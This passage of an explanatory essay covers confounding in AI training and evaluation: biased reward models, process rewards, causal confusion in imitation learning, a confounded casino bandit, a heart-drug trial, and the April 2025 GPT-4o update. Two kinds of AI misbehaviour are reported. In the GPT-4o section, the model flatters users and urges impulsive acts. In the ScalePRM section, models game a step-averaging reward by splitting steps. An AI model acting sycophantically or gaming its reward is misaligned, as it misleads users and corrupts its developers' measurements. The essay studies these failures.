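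It is not clear why the method works. Nothing in its training objective distinguishes a cause of approval from a feature that merely accompanies it, so a planted phrase that helps predict choices could end up in the "causal" part. The limits on information may explain much of the method's success. Without them, accuracy on familiar dialogue data with the planted phrase fell from 70.6% to 46.0%, worse than guessing.

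### Training on edited answers

Edited answers can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed a given fault, had GPT-4o add the fault to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to prefer the chosen answer to this edited version. On average, the rate at which the models disagreed with raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

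The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the original models had not favoured lists or flattery more than raters did. This is likely because the added feature always appears in the worse answer of each pair, so the model learns to mark it down instead of ignoring it. If raters like lists, a reward model that marks them down will predict the raters' choices less accurately.

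In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use ties to teach a reward model to ignore features that should not count. A language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Both answers are then useless, so the correct result is a tie, even if one is longer or more polished.

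They report gains of up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with up to 13.2% in safety and 7.2% in reasoning. The method needs a list of good features but not a list of misleading ones. If the language model listed thoroughness as a good feature and made answers more thorough by lengthening them, the training pairs could teach the length bias again. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules to change surface features while keeping the main content, which avoids free rewriting by a language model but limits the changes to what the rules can express.

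### Raters with different aims

Raters also differ in ways the data may not record. One may want the most helpful answer, while another wants the least harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) called such influences hidden context. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar credit them with showing that averaging over hidden context amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

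A single score fitted to raters who disagree can put one answer first even when most raters prefer another. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, while A wins 60% against each of the others. A score fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would therefore put B first. Without the comparisons involving C, which no rater ranks first, the score would put A first.

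Hidden context can occur without confounding. The Borda result, for example, would occur even if developers assigned prompts to raters at random. Confounding arises when raters write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. Expertise then influences both the texts and the choices, so a reward model could overrate jargon for everyone.

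Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of confounding on a data set in which raters had judged one group of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial judgements by the opposite standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often a rater's aim matched the type of prompt, and gave each reward model the rater's aim as an input. When the two always matched in training, all three of their model designs scored below 55% on mismatched pairs, including one that used an adversarial predictor to remove information about the prompt type.

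Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched pairs, and the adversarial design then had a clear advantage. It used the overlap in the data better, but it could not make up for missing overlap. Real records also rarely include the rater's aim, which the models in this experiment received as an input.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons and favour controlled experiments over passive data collection. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) mentions a proposal to remove confounding with instrumental variables, and treats sensitivity analysis and partial identification of preferences as future research. Developers can assign prompts to raters at random, an option doctors seldom have with treatments. Random assignment would break the link between a rater's aims and the prompts they see, but a layperson may be a poor judge of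 answers to a specialist's question.

### Scores for single steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as a line of algebra, and not just the final answer. To produce training labels without human graders, developers can have a language model continue from a step many times and check how often it reaches the correct answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two kinds of label. The soft label is the share of K continuations that succeed:

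soft label = (1/K) × number of continuations that reach the correct answer

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, so it depends on how many continuations the developers try. If each continuation has a 10% chance of success, the hard label has a 57% chance of being 1 with 8 continuations and an 81% chance with 16.

Soft labels allow a fair comparison between possible next steps in the same partial solution. As in MoGo's simulated games, no hidden circumstance influences both the step and the result. Comparing steps from different stages is another matter. In this invented solution, the soft label is the chance of success after each step:

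| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds a suitable method | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| 2. Restates the problem | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 3. Solves the main equation | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| 4. Introduces confusing notation | 80% | 70% | −10 points |

Step 4 does harm, but its label is 70%, much higher than the 40% for step 1, which doubled the chance of success. Step 4's label is high because the problem was nearly solved before the step began. The same timing bias made the gesture at the second checkpoint look indispensable.

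Subtracting the chance of success before the step removes the bias. The result is called the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s) in Russo's notation. The four advantages add up to 50 percentage points, the whole rise from 20% to 70%, because the intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based reward shaping.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) builds a reward on this idea. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes that reward as combining the current model's success rate after a step with the improvement that the step brings for a separate reference model. The choice of reference model matters because one that could solve the problem from any point, or could never solve it, would show zero improvement for every step.

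Advantages are also noisier than the labels they come from, because each is the difference between two estimates. To measure the 10-point loss at step 4 with a standard error of 5 points, developers would need about 150 continuations before the step and 150 after it. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), labels from continuations also take a lot of computation, are less accurate for early steps, and do not reliably identify wrong steps.

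Subtraction corrects for timing, but the result still measures a step's usefulness rather than its correctness. A language model may make an arithmetic error and correct it two lines later, which barely changes the chance of success. It may also take a correct step that leads nowhere. The survey cites DuaShepherd, a reward model with separate scores for a step's correctness and the chance of final success, which performed better than a model that used only the chance of success.

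Rewarding the average score of the steps creates a different problem. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward that gave 40% of its weight to step correctness and 60% to the final verdict did worst of the versions tested, because models learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong step averages 75%, but splitting each correct step into three raises the average to 90%. If the reward is instead the sum of the advantages, splitting doesn't raise it, because the advantages of the smaller steps add up to the same total. Selective Advantage, the best version in *ScalePRM*, reached 44.0% on three sets of maths problems, about 3 points more than two alternatives.

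A newer result from programming shows that subtraction helps only if the values are sound. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses a language model to score coding agents' unfinished attempts against a rubric. The model scored one attempt at each of 500 software problems every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the attempts and their final outcomes were the same at both steps. Accurate probabilities of success would rise in some attempts and fall in others, and their average over the same attempts would stay level.

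The scores also became worse predictions, with cross-entropy, a measure of error, rising from 0.755 to 3.514. Answering 50% every time would give 0.693. *Before the Rollout Ends* attributes this to a bias towards longer attempts, and concludes that the scores are suitable only for comparing attempts at the same step. Subtracting the previous score would not fix this, because an agent would still gain almost 0.05 on average for every ten further steps, whether or not those steps helped.

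## Does acting on the estimate and measuring again correct it?

A hidden fact can influence a policy's choices only through something the policy observes. If nothing a system observes indicates whether it is ahead, it will buy the item equally often when ahead and when behind. Comparing its own games with and without the item will then give the item's true average effect. This is the main reason to expect that a system can correct a biased estimate by acting on it and measuring again.

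Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that when an agent learns from its own experience, no unobserved confounder influences both its exploratory actions and its rewards, so the conditional probabilities in its data are causal. They conclude that causal models can help most when an agent learns offline, typically from the experience of others.

### The imitator's second round

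The imitator that learned from winners' games without the mid-game state bought the item in 61.7% of its games, and its win rate fell to 49.4%. The following figures continue that invented example and do not come from a published study. Suppose the developers let the imitator play and then retrain it on its own wins. It buys the item as often when it is behind as when it is ahead, so it wins 47.5% of its games with the item and 52.5% without it. The item's share of its wins is

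0.617 × 0.475 / (0.617 × 0.475 + 0.383 × 0.525) = 59.3%

The retrained policy therefore buys the item 59.3% of the time. Each further round multiplies the odds of a purchase by 0.475/0.525, or about 0.905:

| Policy | Purchases | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original players | 45.0% | 50.25% |
| Round 1, trained on the players' wins | 61.7% | 49.4% |
| Round 2, trained on its own wins | 59.3% | 49.5% |
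| Round 3 | 56.9% | 49.7% |
| Round 8 | 44.4% | 50.3% |
| Round 52 | 1.0% | 52.5% |

The imitator takes seven rounds of its own games to correct the error from one round of confounded games. A system that compared its own win rates with and without the item would learn faster. After about 1,700 games, the true difference of 5 percentage points would be twice its standard error, and the system could stop buying the item.

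The developers also have to analyze the new games separately from the old ones. If they pooled 2,000 games by the imitator with the 2,000 original games, the win rate would be 56.5% with the item and 42.2% without it, so the item would still appear to help. They would need about 14,000 new games before the pooled win rates were equal.

A policy's own data can still mislead if the policy takes the state as input and the analyst ignores it, so the developers have to record all of the policy's inputs and adjust for them. The policy also has to vary its choices. If it always makes the useless gesture after the second checkpoint, its new runs will have the same timing bias as the old ones.

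### Causal confusion in imitation learning

New runs can also correct a mistake about why an expert acted. In an example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a neural network learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images, which show a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's behaviour accurately. But on the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives better.

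The network is wrong about what caused the driver's action, whereas a system that trusts the item's win rate is wrong about the item's effect on winning. Both errors involve confounding. In the driving case, the previous situation and action influence both the light and the driver's next action.

To test for the problem, de Haan and colleagues made two versions of five standard control tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. One version showed the imitator the expert's previous action, for example as a small number on the screen. The other replaced it with random noise or left the image unchanged. The networks and demonstrations were the same in both. Imitators that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never performed as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions in new recordings more accurately than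 the other imitators but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game GTA V. An imitator with access to the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The number of collisions varied widely in both cases.

Their solution has two stages:

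1. They train one network to imitate the expert using any subset of the available variables, by hiding a random selection of variables during training. With n variables there are 2^n subsets, or about a billion for the 30 variables they used in Pong.
2. They search for the right subset by intervening. In one version, they run the policy with different subsets, record the total reward of each run, and estimate how much each variable helps. In the other, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree most.

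After a few dozen runs on two simple tasks, the policy from the first version of the search performed almost as well as imitators that did not have the distracting information. The search also identified the correct variables. A competing method needed about 1,500 runs on the hopping robot. In Pong and another Atari game, the policy matched an imitator that used the same compressed images without the added number.

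Asking the expert worked on the two simple tasks but not on the Atari games, which De Haan and colleagues suspect is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. They tested their solution only on tasks where they had added the distracting information themselves, and left realistic driving to future work.

### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

A system can also draw the wrong conclusion from a record of its own actions. In an example from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who always knows where the prize is, so the box opened in the records always contains the prize. The model doesn't know where the prize is and picks box 1 at random. If it treats this pick as if the expert had made it, it will be certain of finding the prize, although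 the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model can learn from the results of an action but not from having chosen it. They illustrate this with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 first and loses. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 7.7%. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because an expert would probably have chosen the best machine.

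Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 plays for each method. The model that treated its choices as evidence mostly played a wrong machine in two of its three runs, while the model that treated them as interventions ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three. These six runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to measure how often it causes failure.

A language model has the same problem when it treats its earlier sentences as though a well-informed person had written them. Ortega and colleagues warn that if developers add a model's output to its training data, retraining will confirm its errors. Similarly, if the developers retrained the imitator on all its games, including losses, it would go on buying the item 61.7% of the time. It would learn from its choices only if the developers used the results of the games, for example by keeping only the wins.

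One solution is to let the model act and then have the expert say what they would have done at that point. Developers train the model to predict the expert's action, but the run continues from the model's own action. This requires an expert during training. A recording stops being useful once the model acts differently from the expert, because it doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording may not help, because the hidden facts could differ. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem that more data would not solve. They also expected self-delusion to matter little where the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

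### Later work on both problems

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) discusses causal confusion and self-delusion together and notes that researchers have studied variations under several other names. One is the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats the previous action because experts usually do. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses this problem without new runs. Its method can be simpler than that of de Haan and colleagues because it assumes that the previous action is the misleading variable.

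Other methods also try to work from recordings alone, but they require stronger assumptions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) considers hidden disturbances that affect both an expert's actions and the situations that follow. If disturbances k steps apart are independent, the part of the run that ended k steps ago can serve as an instrumental variable for the current situation. A disturbance that lasted for the whole run would violate this assumption. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also assumes that the disturbance is added to the expert's action. Without this additional assumption, the causal effect is not identifiable, and researchers can only calculate bounds on it.

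Researchers in robotics and driving still study causal confusion and disagree about some of its details. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) disputes the view that a learner must first separate its observations into independent factors. De Haan and colleagues had found that their method worked worse without this separation. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people looked to guide a policy towards the features that caused their actions. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) tests driving software in a simulator that responds to the software's actions, and combines imitation with reinforcement learning. *BPP* (2026) treats misleading correlations as the conventional explanation for robots' trouble learning from long histories, and examines whether it still applies to newer methods that predict several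 actions at a time.

### The cost of finding out

Testing a harmful action means accepting the harm it does. In the 1,700 games needed to show that the item is harmful, the imitator would lose about 52 games that it would have won without buying it. MoGo lost only simulated games while reducing the weight of its biased estimates. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a learner gets into. They propose running the candidate policies and measuring the reward instead, but some of these policies would brake only when the brake light was already on. This kind of test is reasonable in Pong but not on a public road. A cautious system may therefore avoid an action that it needs to test.

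### A casino where the average hides the best choice

An experiment can also give a correct average that is useless for the decision. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines that can sense whether a player is drunk. Half of the players are drunk, and half of the time the machines' lights are blinking. Together these two facts determine which machine a player is drawn to, although the players don't know this. The casino sets the chance of winning to be low on that machine:

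| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10% (natural choice) | 50% | 40% | 20% (natural choice) |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10% (natural choice) | 20% (natural choice) | 40% |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, and inspectors test this by paying randomly chosen players to use a randomly chosen machine. Each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time in this test, so the casino passes.

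The inspectors' figure is not confounded, but it does not help a player choose, because both machines have the same average. A player who noticed which machine she wanted to play and then played the other would win 45% of the time. Her inclination is useful because it reflects facts she isn't aware of.

Bareinboim and colleagues therefore recommend recording what a person is about to do before choosing the action. They tested this in simulations of 1,000 plays each, using Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is best. The standard version won about 150 fewer games than a player who always made the best choice. Adding the player's intention as an input removed most of this loss, reducing it to about 11 games. Also starting with the ordinary players' results reduced it to about 1.

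In a second version of the casino, the machine with the higher win rate differs between the observational and experimental data. Ordinary players win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but with random assignment the rates are 35% and 37.5%. An experiment would therefore lead visitors to choose machine 2 and win 37.5% of the time, but they would win 45% of the time if they again did the opposite of what they were inclined to do.

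This method can help a system that advises people who know or sense more than the record contains. For example, before a trial assigns a treatment, a hospital could ask doctors which one they intend to give. The method would not help the imitator in the item example, because the imitator's inclinations reflect no information beyond the record.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The casino's inspectors measured wins, which is what the players cared about. Random assignment is less useful if researchers measure a proxy, because the experiment then shows an action's effect on the proxy. That may differ from its effect on the goal, even if the proxy and the goal are strongly correlated.

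After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide can suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first tested one of three drugs on each patient, which suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). They then randomly assigned those 1,727 patients to receive an active drug or a placebo.

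After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial. The final totals were 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

Every patient in the comparison had already responded well to a drug, as measured by the proxy. A trial that counted only extra heartbeats would probably have favoured the drugs, and enrolling more patients would have made that conclusion look more certain.

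Medical researchers call a measure like this a surrogate, because it stands in for an outcome that is difficult or expensive to measure. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, discusses the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the antiarrhythmic drugs as an example.

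One possible cause is a second effect of the treatment that bypasses the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a long-term risk of lethal toxicity. Suppose the surrogate is extra heartbeats, which raise a patient's risk of death from 2% to 4%. If a drug eliminates them but separately adds 5 percentage points of risk, the patient's risk rises to 7%.

Confounding can also make a surrogate misleading. If damaged heart muscle caused both the extra beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats would not save anyone. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Random assignment would not reveal the problem unless the researchers also counted deaths, because it would randomize the drug but not the heart damage. Confounding alone would explain only why the drugs failed to help, so the extra deaths must have had another cause.

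The trial corrected the mistaken belief because its researchers measured deaths, but its result applies most directly to patients like those it enrolled. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have often extended that result to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they use approval as a proxy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's built-in instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

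OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the second and more detailed of the company's two accounts of what happened. It explains that OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and more recent data.

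Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions in ordinary use, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the model.

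OpenAI was in a position to know these facts about its own work, but its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is less certain. The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says plainly that the model became overly supportive because the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second account says more cautiously that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. OpenAI believed that these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the shift larger. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

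Neither account reports comparing the update with a version that left out only the thumbs signal, which would have directly tested how much the signal contributed.

An A/B test normally assigns users to versions at random, so confounding probably doesn't explain the favourable result. Users may really have preferred the new version during the test. In that case, a larger test would have measured the same preference more precisely, and another round of training on thumbs ratings would have rewarded the same behaviour again. The mistake was to treat users' immediate approval as a sufficient measure of whether the model was good for them.

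OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, and let some volunteers try certain models early. In its first account, it had said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

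### What new data cannot correct

New data can remove the bias from a hidden cause that influenced the original choices but cannot influence the new ones. It can also correct some of the other errors that Goodhart's law covers. If a system buys five copies of an item that nobody had bought more than once, its next games will show what five copies do. If it chose one of ten equally bad items because that item had the highest win rate by luck, the win rate will tend to fall back towards 47.5% in new games. An opponent who benefits from the system's mistakes is harder to deal with, because they can adapt after each round.

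Someone still has to decide which outcome to measure. The heart trial had a clear outcome because its purpose was to prevent deaths. For a chatbot, long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure than a thumbs-up, but it is also a proxy, since a person can stay satisfied for years with an adviser who never tells them they are wrong.
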